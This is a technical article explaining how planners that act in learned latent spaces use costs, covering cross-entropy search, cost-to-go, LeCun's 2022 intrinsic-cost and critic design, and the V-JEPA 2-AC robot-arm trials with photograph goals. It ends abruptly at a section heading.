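# Specifying goals and costs for planners that act in learned latent spaces

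## How a planner searches a learned latent space, and what its cost must do

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, planning means choosing actions by predicting what they would lead to. A planner needs a model that makes the predictions and a cost, a number that scores each predicted outcome (lower is better). *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) traces this method to the optimal control and operations research of the 1960s and 1970s, and to chemical process control, where it came to be called model-predictive control (MPC).

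An engineer who runs a chemical process can usually describe its state with a few temperatures and flow rates, and define the cost on those. A robot with a camera has only images, so researchers have trained neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers and predict how the list changes when the robot acts. The planner compares outcomes using these learned numbers, so the user has to express the goal in them too, and can do so only through the cost. If the cost is wrong, the planner will steer the robot toward the wrong outcome even with a perfect model.

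### Encoder, predictor and rollout

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding or latent. Embeddings lie in the latent space. A second network, the predictor, takes an embedding and an action and estimates the next embedding. Together, the encoder and predictor form a latent world model. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small one, with about 15 million parameters, that encodes each camera frame as 192 numbers.

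Write E for the encoder, F for the predictor and a_0, a_1 and so on for the actions. Then:

z_0 = E(current image)

z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t)

In a rollout, the planner applies the second line repeatedly, feeding each estimate back in as the next input. A sequence of H actions gives H imagined embeddings, z_1 to z_H, where H is the planning horizon. Rollouts take little compute because they don't generate images. But every step after the first starts from an estimate, so errors accumulate as H grows.

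LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict embeddings rather than pixels. Maes and colleagues trained it on recorded images and actions, without rewards or a task. Training penalises the gap between the predicted next embedding and the embedding of the actual next frame. A further loss term stops the encoder from giving every image the same embedding, which would make predictions perfect but useless. The user supplies a goal after training, usually as a picture of the finished state, and the same encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding, z_g.

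### One round of search, then another

The planner now has to find actions whose rollout ends near z_g. Actions are continuous, so it cannot try them all. Most of the planners in this field use the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search that samples, keeps the best and samples again around them. With the settings of Maes and colleagues, one round goes like this:

1. The planner draws 300 action sequences, each five planning steps long, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
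2. It rolls out every sequence through the predictor, always from the same z_0.
3. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last imagined embedding and the goal embedding.
4. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, the "elites", and throws away the other 270.
5. It resets the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those of the elites, ready for the next draw.

On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into a target position, the planner runs up to 30 such rounds and takes the mean of the last Gaussian as its plan. It may imagine as many as 9,000 futures to produce a single plan. That plan is not guaranteed to be the best available, because CEM can settle in a local optimum. CEM also gets much harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows. Still, this method is close to standard, and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025)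 describes a nearly identical algorithm.

The goal enters only at step 3. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out, CEM ranks candidates by cost alone, so anything that does not change the cost cannot affect the choice of plan. Other search methods also rely on the cost alone. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) gives lower-cost sequences exponentially more weight when it updates the plan, and gradient-based planners adjust the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost.

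Once it has a plan, the agent executes some or all of it, takes a new image, encodes it and plans again. This outer loop is MPC. The number of steps executed before replanning varies a lot. LeWorldModel's planner executes all five planned steps. The two-room navigation task in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same horizon, but each planned action lasts for five environment steps, so the agent acts for 25 environment steps before taking a new image. The single-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which controls a real robot arm, considers 2,400 candidates in each of 15 rounds. It plans six steps ahead but executes only one before replanning.

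Replanning corrects prediction errors because a new observation replaces the drifting estimate. It doesn't correct errors in the cost, which scores new candidates the same way it scored the old ones. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured the effect of feedback alone in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. On sixteen simulated manipulation tasks, with a five-step rollout and an image of the completed task as the goal, replanning after every step raised the success rate from 23% to only 30%.

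### Running cost, terminal cost and cost-to-go

The squared distance in step 3 is a special case of a more general objective, which control theorists write as a sum along the rollout plus a term for its end:

J = c(z_0, a_0) + c(z_1, a_1) + … + c(z_{H-1}, a_{H-1}) + V(z_H)

Here c is the running cost, which penalizes things like time, energy use and coming too close to another car at each step. V is the terminal cost, which scores the rollout's final state and stands in for everything that would happen afterwards. Many versions also multiply later terms by a discount factor so that they count for less. Chess programs have the same structure. AlphaZero, as Bertsekas describes it, searches some moves ahead and then uses a trained evaluator to score the position instead of searching the rest of the game. Yann LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous agents also scores the present and future separately.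 A fixed intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, and a trained critic predicts future values of that cost.

Latent planners mostly use the barest version. They set c to zero and take

V(z_H) = ||z_H - z_g||

the distance between the last imagined embedding and the goal embedding, or embedding distance for short. Variants abound. LeWorldModel squares the distance, which leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged, while *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds up absolute differences, which can change it. Alrasheed and colleagues score a rollout by its closest approach to the target. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, add up the distance at every imagined step, which turns it into a running cost. In their two-room task this succeeded in 97% of episodes, against 89% when only the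 last step counted. Swapping MPPI for CEM, with the summed cost in place, moved the figure by a single point. So in that environment the form of the cost mattered more than the choice of search, though it is one small environment.

What would the ideal terminal cost be? Control theory has an exact answer, the cost-to-go: the total cost still to be paid from a state until the goal, if the agent acts as well as possible from there. Write it V*. It is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman recursion:

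V*(z) = min over a of [ c(z, a) + V*(F(z, a)) ]

In words, the remaining cost from here is the cost of the best next step plus the remaining cost from wherever that step leads. (This is the undiscounted form, for a world without chance.)

A planner with V* as its terminal cost makes optimal choices at any horizon, even a single step, because V* already accounts for all costs beyond the horizon. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) derives this result on the conditions that the planner and V* use the same discount factor and that no constraints apply past the horizon. For most problems of interest nobody can compute V*, so the planner has to use an approximate V. The paper cites a result by Bertsekas that looking ahead with an approximate V and executing only the first action amounts to one step of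 Newton's method, the classical scheme for solving equations by successive correction, applied to the Bellman equation. A few steps of search therefore remove much of the error in V. In the paper's highway traffic simulations, a truck that looked three steps ahead with a learned terminal cost had no collisions and the lowest total cost of any set-up tested. However, the truck's state consisted of positions, speeds and lanes rather than embeddings.

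### A wall with one door

A small grid, with coordinates standing in for embeddings, shows how much embedding distance can differ from cost-to-go. The agent is at (2,5) and the goal is at (8,5). A wall fills the column x=5 except for a door at y=1. Each step costs 1 and moves the agent one cell along an axis, or leaves it in place if the wall is in the way.

The straight-line distance to the goal is 6, but the shortest route takes 14 steps, seven to the door and seven from there to the goal.

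| Cell | Straight distance to the goal | Steps left (cost-to-go) |
|---|---|---|
| (2,5), the start | 6.0 | 14 |
| (2,2) | 6.7 | 11 |
| (4,5), against the wall | 4.0 | 12 |
| (4,1), beside the door | 5.7 | 8 |
| (5,1), the door | 5.0 | 7 |
| (6,1) | 4.5 | 6 |
| (6,2) | 3.6 | 5 |

A planner that looks three steps ahead and minimises straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the rollout will move to (4,5), the best cell it can find, at distance 4. It then stays there, because every three-step plan from (4,5) either ends further from the goal or bumps against the wall, and replanning from the same cell gives the same result.

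Cost-to-go ranks the options differently. After three steps, the agent could be at (2,2) with 11 steps left or at (4,5) with 12, so (2,2) ranks higher even though it is farther from the goal in a straight line. The cell (4,5) is on the route, but the agent reaches it in two steps and wastes the third by moving into the wall. The bigger problem is getting out of (4,5), and the Bellman recursion gives the way out directly. The best neighbour is (4,4), which has 11 steps left, so the cost-to-go at (4,5) is 1 + 11 = 12. A planner using this cost would turn towards the door even if it looked only one step ahead.

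The straight-distance planner can find the door by looking further ahead, but from (4,5) it needs at least seven steps. After six it can be no further along than (6,1), at distance 4.5, which still scores worse than standing at the wall. After seven it can reach (6,2), at distance 3.6, which scores better. With four possible moves per step, the longer search covers 16,384 action sequences instead of 64. Adding up the distance at every step, the choice that helped Terver and colleagues, raises the minimum to ten steps here, because each step towards the door now counts against the plan. Their rollouts were 90 steps long, enough for the progress after a detour to outweigh the distance added along it.

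The grid is a simplified example, but researchers have found the same pattern in richer settings. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) planned from images in a nearly identical layout, two rooms joined by a doorway. They describe how the necessary first moves of a detour can score worse than moves that achieve nothing if the rollout ends too early. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, whose predictions are exact, and scored candidates by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. With a five-step rollout, success still fell from 92% when the target was five steps ahead to 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better prediction would have made almost no difference.

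Walls and detours, which can make the cost slope the wrong way, explain only part of that result, because the distance to the target shrinks almost steadily along expert demonstrations in these tasks. The larger problem is that the cost is nearly flat when the target is far beyond the rollout. Good and poor candidates then get nearly the same score, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

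### What a cost has to get right

A cost must first identify the right end state by assigning its lowest values to outcomes the user would accept. Embedding distance is always zero at the goal picture, so its suitability as a cost depends on which other outcomes come close to zero. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that an embedding can contain an object's position and orientation accurately enough for another network to read them off, while those quantities barely affect the distance between embeddings. A rollout that moves the arm to the right position but leaves the object askew may then score nearly as well as one that finishes the job. This mismatch between what the cost rewards and what the user wants is called goal misspecification, and more search will not fix it.

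The cost must also rank the states on the way to the goal. CEM chooses its elites by rank, so any terminal cost that orders the reachable states as cost-to-go does would work equally well, even if its values differ. The ranking matters more when the horizon is short. A planner that looks three steps ahead depends on it almost entirely, while one whose horizon reaches the goal needs little guidance along the way.

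The cost must also be accurate for the candidates the search favors. A search selects the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the candidate is good or because the model underestimates its cost. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked a gradient-based planner in a simulated maze. Its early updates improved both the predicted and the executed result, but later updates reduced only the predicted error. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports the same pattern for CEM, with the true cost sometimes rising as the predicted cost falls. A cost that is accurate on average over recorded data can still fail in planning, because a search that evaluates thousands of candidates per plan has many chances to find one whose cost is underestimated.

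## The cost module LeCun proposed in 2022

Embedding distance scores only how closely an outcome resembles the goal. It does not penalize an imagined route for taking a robot arm across a hot stove. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a much broader cost in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. This cost covers the agent's own condition and its basic drives as well as the task. The position paper, dated 27 June 2022, describes an agent that nobody had built, and LeCun writes that almost all of the paper's ideas come from earlier work.

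The agent has six modules. A perception module encodes what the sensors pick up, a world model predicts future states, and an actor searches for actions. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. The cost module takes a current or imagined state and returns a single number, which LeCun calls the energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort.

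### A weighted sum of fixed and trained terms

With s for the state's representation, the cost is:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u_1 IC_1(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v_1 TC_1(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a set of fixed functions that score the current state. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, a set of learned functions that predict future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v, and can change them to make the agent focus on different things at different times. The agent generally scores a candidate plan by adding up C over the imagined states, from s[1] to s[T].

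Every term has to be differentiable, meaning the agent can calculate how a small change in s would change the cost. If the world model is differentiable too, the agent can plan using gradients. LeCun prefers this to trial-and-error search because it is more efficient, but he allows other search methods where the cost changes abruptly.

For a robot, the intrinsic terms would include measurements of excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, chemicals or voltages, high power consumption, and a nearly empty battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview published four months before the paper, also lists violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints. Other terms would act as drives. For example, a legged robot could have a lower cost when it stands up, which would push it to learn to walk. LeCun also suggests terms for curiosity, having a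 visible effect on the world, human company and praise, and empathy, which would raise the cost when nearby people are in pain.

These proposals differ greatly in difficulty. An engineer can read battery charge from a sensor and write a formula for it in minutes, but nobody has a comparable formula for another person's pain, and the paper doesn't propose one.

### Why the intrinsic cost is immutable

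LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to alter the intrinsic cost. He says this is to prevent "behavioral collapse" or a drift towards bad behavior. He doesn't spell out the mechanism, but one is easy to see. If training could change the cost function, an agent could lower its cost by making the function return a low number everywhere, which is far easier than improving its situation. Keeping the function fixed prevents this.

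The weights u_1 through u_k are a partial exception because the configurator may change them, and a weight of zero would switch a term off. LeCun recognizes some of this danger and suggests restricting the configurator to simple reweighting of the intrinsic terms, because more complex adjustments could make the basic drives hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails. But he sets no lower limit on the weights, so the configurator could learn to switch off the heat term without changing the term itself.

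The state s also comes from trained networks, so the effect of a fixed function can change when its inputs change. This is one reason no latent-space planner has an intrinsic-cost module yet. Researchers disagree about whether such a module would make an agent safe.

None of the three formulas includes a user's goal. In LeCun's design, the configurator turns a task into subgoals and sets up the cost for each, mainly through the critic. In his example of a robot assembling parts, a trained network could measure how far the scene is from satisfying a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" The critic therefore predicts future intrinsic cost, so that the agent needs fewer rollouts, and also scores progress on a subgoal. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to choose subgoals, and he calls this module the most mysterious part of the proposal.

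### Training the critic on remembered costs

In February 2022, Meta AI's preview still listed the training of the critic among the things to be worked out. The June paper gives a procedure for the prediction job:

1. The agent perceives or imagines a state s_τ at time τ, and the intrinsic cost module computes IC(s_τ).
2. The module writes the time, the state and the cost to memory.
3. Later, the critic retrieves an old state s_τ, together with the intrinsic cost from δ steps after it, IC(s_{τ+δ}).
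4. The critic predicts the later cost from the earlier state, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error.

The loss is

L = || IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ) ||²

The caption to the paper's diagram has C in place of TC, but the version in the main text makes more sense because C already includes the present intrinsic cost. Training TC is ordinary regression, with a remembered state as the input and a remembered cost as the label. LeCun presents this as the simplest scenario and mentions that the target could also combine several future costs, for example as an expected discounted sum. He does not say how to choose δ.

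Suppose a robot brushes against a heater while crossing a workshop. Its intrinsic cost has a single term, for heat, and all weights are 1. The table shows what the memory would hold after one crossing, with the critic's training targets for δ = 2. The last column gives a discounted sum of all later costs, in which each further step of delay halves a cost's weight. This sum assumes the robot meets no more heat after the crossing.

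| Time | Place | Intrinsic cost now | Target with δ = 2 | Discounted sum of later costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doorway | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Middle of the room | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Near the heater | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Touching the heater | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Past the heater | 0 | not yet known | 0 |
| 5 | Far wall | 0 | not yet known | 0 |

If the critic predicts 1 for the middle of the room (the second row), its error is 3 and its loss is 9. One gradient step on the prediction, with a step size of 0.1, moves it from 1 to 1.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. (A real critic would adjust its network's parameters, which would also shift its predictions for similar states.) After enough repetitions, it predicts 4. The robot now has a warning in the middle of the room, two steps before the burn, without having to simulate those steps.

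The third row shows the weakness of a fixed delay. Near the heater, the burn is one step away, but the critic learns to predict 0 because two steps later the robot has moved on. Adding the present intrinsic cost gives C = 1, the same as at the doorway. A planner in the middle of the room that looked one step ahead would rate a step towards the heater and a step back to the doorway as equally good. If the critic's target were the discounted sum, the totals would be 5 and 1.5, and the planner would turn back. A two-step rollout would also account for the burn, through the intrinsic cost, but the critic is meant to reduce the need for such rollouts.

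### How far the critic is a value function

LeCun's slides for a July 2022 summer school in Les Houches, France, *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, describe the trainable cost as "Equivalent to a critic in RL". In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from rewards, and the critic is a value function, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) defines as the expected discounted sum of future rewards. When costs replace rewards, the agent minimizes this sum instead of maximizing it.

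The equivalence holds for the critic's role, since both functions estimate future costs from a state so that the agent doesn't have to simulate the future in full. It doesn't hold for LeCun's loss, which trains the critic to predict the cost at a single later moment. But if an agent had a separate critic for each delay (one step, two steps and so on), all trained on the same behavior, it could multiply each prediction by the matching discount and add the results to get the value function. In the workshop, for example, the critics for one, two and three steps would predict 0, 1 and 4 at the doorway, and 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5, the figure in the last column.

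Most critics in reinforcement learning don't wait for the whole sum. They bootstrap, which means that they use their own estimate for a later state as part of the target for an earlier one. LeCun compares his procedure "at a general level" to the critic training in A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning method. According to *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2018), A2C's target combines several steps of actual rewards with the critic's estimate for the state at the end of them:

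r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and n the number of recorded steps. LeCun's loss has no equivalent of the final term, because its target is a cost already stored in memory. This keeps the critic from training on its own errors. But bootstrapping lets a critic combine experiences that never occurred together. Suppose the robot once walked from the middle of the room to a spot near the heater and stopped, and on another day started at that spot and touched the heater. A bootstrapping critic that has learned the value 4 for the spot near the heater can give the middle of the room a target of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. LeCun's version would need a single sequence that contained both movements.

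The world model could supply that sequence, because the memory accepts imagined states as well as perceived ones. This works only because LeCun's intrinsic cost is a known function inside the agent, so it can score a burn that never happened. In most reinforcement learning, he points out, the environment supplies the reward and the agent doesn't know the function behind it, so the agent has to try an action to find out what it is worth. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lecture notes on the same proposal, treat the known cost function as a main difference from reinforcement learning. Training the critic on imagined states would save a robot a lot of damage, but it would also train the critic on whatever errors the world model makes.

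The same notes say that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. It's hard to see how the 2022 loss would produce such changes. Its only label is the intrinsic cost, so a social norm can affect the critic only if following or breaking it later changes an intrinsic term, such as the one for praise, and a norm that nobody enforces would have no effect.

Both kinds of critic depend on how the agent behaves. An ordinary value function is specific to one policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and A2C trains its critic on rewards from the current policy. LeCun's critic learns from whatever is in the memory. Suppose the robot passes through the middle of the room twice, touching the heater the first time and turning away the second. For δ = 2 the targets are 4 and 0, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 2. If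 the robot turned away three times out of four, the average would be 1. The cost-to-go would be 0 in both cases because it assumes the best possible actions.

A critic trained this way will therefore be too pessimistic about states in which the agent used to act badly. The problem could get worse if the memory also keeps imagined states from plans that the search rejected, since the critic would then learn from the predicted outcomes of those bad plans too. LeCun notes that the stored states may include information about the actions taken or planned, which would let the critic tell such cases apart. He doesn't discuss which records to keep or when to discard old ones.

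The agent also uses its trained critic differently from A2C. A2C uses the critic's estimate as a baseline, subtracting it from the return the agent actually got and reinforcing actions that did better than expected. That calculation needs only the critic's output. LeCun's actor would also use the critic's slope, to learn which way to move the state and hence which way to change the actions. Other reinforcement learning methods do this too, but it requires the slope to be accurate, and the regression loss compares only values. If the critic's error were 0.01 × sin(1000x), where x is the robot's position, its prediction would never be off by more than 0.01, but its slope could be off by as much as 10. A planner that followed that slope would go wrong even though the critic's training loss was close to zero. The intrinsic cost doesn't have this problem, because the agent can differentiate its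 formula exactly.

The slide is right if "equivalent" means that the critic could be trained as a value function, with the discounted sum as its target and records from one policy as its data. But LeCun's way of scoring a plan would then count some costs more than once, because he generally adds up the whole cost C, including the critic, at every imagined step. For the walk from the doorway to the heater, discounted-sum critics give a total of 3 + 5 + 4 = 12, although the robot incurs costs of only 1 and 4. The burn alone contributes 10, because the planner counts it when it happens and again in each earlier prediction. A terminal cost avoids this because the planner adds it only once.

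A working planner with a learned terminal cost already existed. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) had introduced TD-MPC in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*. It plans a few steps ahead in a latent space and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. However, it learns from task rewards rather than a fixed intrinsic cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts its successor, TD-MPC2, among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. Researchers have since trained value functions for JEPA planners too, as in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026).

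### From intrinsic costs to guardrails

LeCun's slides for a New York University seminar, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), still include the 2022 diagram, which shows a cost module with an intrinsic cost and a critic, next to a memory that stores states and costs. In the slides on planning, however, he divides the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". He makes the same division in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024).

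This version gives the user's goal its own term, which the 2022 formulas lacked. The guardrails score every state along the imagined route, as a running cost does, while the task cost scores the last state, as a terminal cost does. The guardrails are now the immutable part of the cost. The drives have become less prominent, and the 2025 slides list intrinsic objectives for curiosity and play among the problems still to solve.

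The critic also has a smaller role. LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favor of model-predictive control, except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. This gives the critic fewer occasions to learn than in 2022, when the agent could train it on any stored state. He also lists learning the cost as an open problem and suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost from observed behavior by giving low values to the trajectories that people or other agents follow. The 2022 paper had already mentioned this method for obtaining a critic from expert demonstrations. It could help with the critic's second job, scoring subgoals, because an expert's demonstration contains information about the task that a record of heat and battery charge does not.

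LeCun's April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models*, keeps the task and guardrail objectives and the advice about the critic. It presents the full architecture as a long-term vision, and the planners he shows as working examples are simpler. One of them, DINO-WM, encodes images with the pretrained network DINOv2 and plans by minimizing the distance to a target image's embedding. Its objective includes no guardrail or critic.

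## A robot arm given photographs as goals: V-JEPA 2-AC

A planner can control a real robot without guardrails, a critic or drives if it has some measure of how close it is to its goal. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta announced in June 2025, moves a robot arm by minimizing the distance between a predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal photograph. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its trials.

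*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had already planned this way in simulation, using CEM to minimize the squared distance to the goal image's embedding. It succeeded in 98% of trials in a maze and 90% on Push-T when the frozen DINOv2 encoder supplied a grid of embeddings, one for each patch of the image. With a single embedding for the whole image, success on Push-T fell to 44%, although the maze result barely changed. The cost formula stayed the same, but the swap affected both the predictor and the cost, so the test doesn't show which of them it degraded more.

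### A frozen encoder and a single distance

V-JEPA 2-AC also encodes each camera frame as a grid, with 16 by 16 cells and 1,408 numbers in each cell. That makes 360,448 numbers per frame, compared with 192 in LeWorldModel. The encoder has about 1 billion parameters. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder.

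The predictor has about 300 million parameters. It learned from less than 62 hours of video in Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each frame comes with seven numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and an action is the change in those numbers over a quarter of a second. The researchers call the video unlabeled because they used no rewards, task descriptions or records of whether an attempt had succeeded, so the predictor learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

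The goal comes in only after training, through the cost:

E(a_1, …, a_T) = || P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ||_1

Here z is the embedding of the current frame, s is the state of the gripper, P is the predicted embedding after T actions, and z_g is the embedding of the goal photograph. The subscript 1 stands for L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two embeddings, P and z_g, which have 360,448 numbers each. The planner uses only this terminal cost, with no running cost.

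Before each movement, CEM runs ten rounds of 800 candidates and keeps the best ten from each round. The horizon is one step, so each candidate is a single movement of the gripper, which the researchers limited to about 13 cm. The full search takes 16 seconds on one graphics card.

With such a short horizon, the planner can make progress only if each useful movement brings the scene closer to the photograph. Assran and colleagues call such tasks greedy. They found that planning one step ahead was enough for their tasks, and that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time.

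### Trials in two labs

The team tested the model without further training on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in Droid. Each arm had one low-resolution camera. The team compared the model with Octo, an imitation-learning robot model already trained on more than a million recorded robot trajectories, which they fine-tuned on all of Droid with images as goals. The table averages results from the two labs, each of which ran ten trials per task.

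| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The differences on the cup tasks are too large to be due to chance, but the results for moving a held box were nearly equal, differing by one success in twenty trials. The robot picked up and placed a box in 65% of trials but succeeded at the grasp alone in only 25%, which is puzzling because the full task requires a grasp. Either the conditions differed between the two tests or chance played a large part. Assran and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they say boxes are hard because the gripper has to open wide enough to fit around them.

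A second comparison kept the search method and the type of cost but replaced the world model with Cosmos, a video generation model from Nvidia. The team fine-tuned Cosmos on Droid and used it to plan, with cost measured as distance to the goal frame in Cosmos's own latent space. In the second lab, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, the same as V-JEPA 2-AC. It never completed a pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

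This comparison was partly a test of speed. Cosmos took four minutes per action with only 80 candidates in each round, scoring about three candidates a second, while V-JEPA 2-AC scored 500 a second. Nobody knows how well Cosmos would have done with 800 candidates per round, which would have taken about 40 minutes per action.

### The cost around one movement

Assran and colleagues also mapped the cost for one of the reaching tasks by varying the gripper's horizontal movement while keeping its height fixed. The movement that led from the starting frame to the goal photograph was (0, −0.1), or 10 cm along one axis. The lowest cost was near (0, −0.05), which is in the right direction but about half the distance.

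The cost surface was fairly smooth and bowl-shaped near its minimum, which makes it easy to search. The undershoot probably comes from the predictor rather than the distance measure, because with a perfect prediction the true movement would produce exactly the goal's embedding and a cost of zero, the lowest possible.

Replanning makes an undershoot fairly harmless when the arm is moving through open space. An arm that starts 10 cm from its target and always covers half the remaining distance would be 1.25 cm away after three steps. In the three reaching tests that the team plotted, the gripper got closer at every step and came within 4 cm of the target. Errors matter more in a grasp, where a small one can make a finger miss the rim of the cup.

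The camera's position causes some of the predictor's error, which the researchers list as a limitation of the system. The robot's commands refer to axes that start at its base, but the base is often out of view, so the model has to infer the directions of the axes from the picture. To measure this problem, the team moved the camera around the table, recorded 200 random movements at each position and compared them with the movements that minimized the cost. The inferred directions were rotated by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position.

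A robot could measure this rotation with a few random movements and correct for it, but the team didn't do so in the trials. Instead, although the model needed no training in the new labs, they tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well, and used it throughout.

### Three photographs and a timetable

The team supplied one goal photograph each for reaching, grasping and moving a held object. For pick-and-place, they supplied three, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. These step counts were fixed, so it would have moved on to the second photograph even if the gripper had missed the object.

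The extra photographs made up for the planner's short horizon. Suppose a cup is on the left of the table and belongs on the right, where the arm already is. If the planner has only the final photograph, moving left to fetch the cup makes the scene look less like the goal, so a one-step search won't choose it. The same problem arises in the example of the wall with one door. If the planner first gets a photograph of the gripper around the cup as its goal, moving left makes the scene look more like the goal.

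People therefore decided the order of the work, where to divide it and how long each part should take, and the planner found the movements in between. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that pick-and-place success was 0% with only the final photograph. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that long tasks are a limitation, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) compares the series of photographs to the way people learn by watching others. People who learn this way can usually also tell when a step has gone wrong, but a fixed timetable includes no check for failed steps.

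A later Meta system planned without intermediate photographs. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on about 2.9 million robot recordings. They kept the L1 cost but planned five steps ahead toward a single final photograph. In 30 trials per task, the largest model grasped the object 67% of the time, held it in the air until the end 50% of the time and completed pick-and-place 27% of the time. The researchers warn against comparing these results directly with V-JEPA 2-AC's because the training data was so different.

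The paper's models can be compared because all used the same planner settings on the real robot. Grasping success rose from 30% with the smallest predictor, which has 22 million parameters, to 67% with the largest. Pick-and-place success rose only from 17% to 27%, a difference of three trials, and several models in between did worse than the smallest. Better prediction may not help much if the cost gives little guidance until the robot is close to the goal.

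*Slot-JEPA* (2026) provides more direct evidence of this weakness. Although it received a visual goal for each stage of a task, a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the model, succeeded in only 20% of the rotation tasks and none of the placement tasks. The paper's own model, which organizes its predictions around objects, reached 83% and 77%. The L1 cost gave weak guidance far from the goal. Even when calculated from actual observations instead of predictions, it tracked the gripper's distance from the goal less closely than the paper's own cost did, so prediction errors can't be the whole explanation.

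### What a photograph over-specifies

Someone who wants a cup on a shelf cares mainly about the cup, but the photograph also includes the arm, the table, the lighting and anything else in view, and the L1 distance counts every cell of the grid. Differences that the robot can't affect, such as a room that has become darker since the photograph was taken, do little harm because they add roughly the same amount to every candidate's cost and hardly change the ranking. The bigger problem is anything the robot can affect, especially the arm, because it takes up so much of the picture.

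Suppose the arm covers 40 of the 256 cells in the goal photograph and the cup covers 6. For simplicity, let each cell that differs from the photograph add 1 to the cost.

- One plan moves the arm to the right place but leaves the cup behind. Six cells lack the cup and six others show it where it shouldn't be, for a cost of 12.
- Another plan carries the cup but stops short, so that only half of the arm's cells match the photograph and none of the cup's do. The arm adds 40 and the cup adds 12, for a cost of 52.

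The search picks the plan that leaves the cup behind, although the other plan is closer to finishing the job. The user cannot indicate through the photograph that the cup matters more than the arm. Designers can adjust the cost, but only crudely. In RoboJEPA's real-robot trials, for instance, Zholus and colleagues fed the model images from a side camera and a wrist camera but gave the wrist view a weight of zero in the cost.

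Another option is to let users leave out whatever doesn't matter. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to follow hand-drawn sketches of the goal. When the scene contained distracting objects, human raters scored its spatial accuracy 1.63 times as high as that of a robot that followed goal images. This result supports the complaint that photographs contain too much detail. But both robots imitated recorded demonstrations instead of minimizing a distance, so the result doesn't show how much that detail harms a planner.

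### What it leaves out, and who takes it

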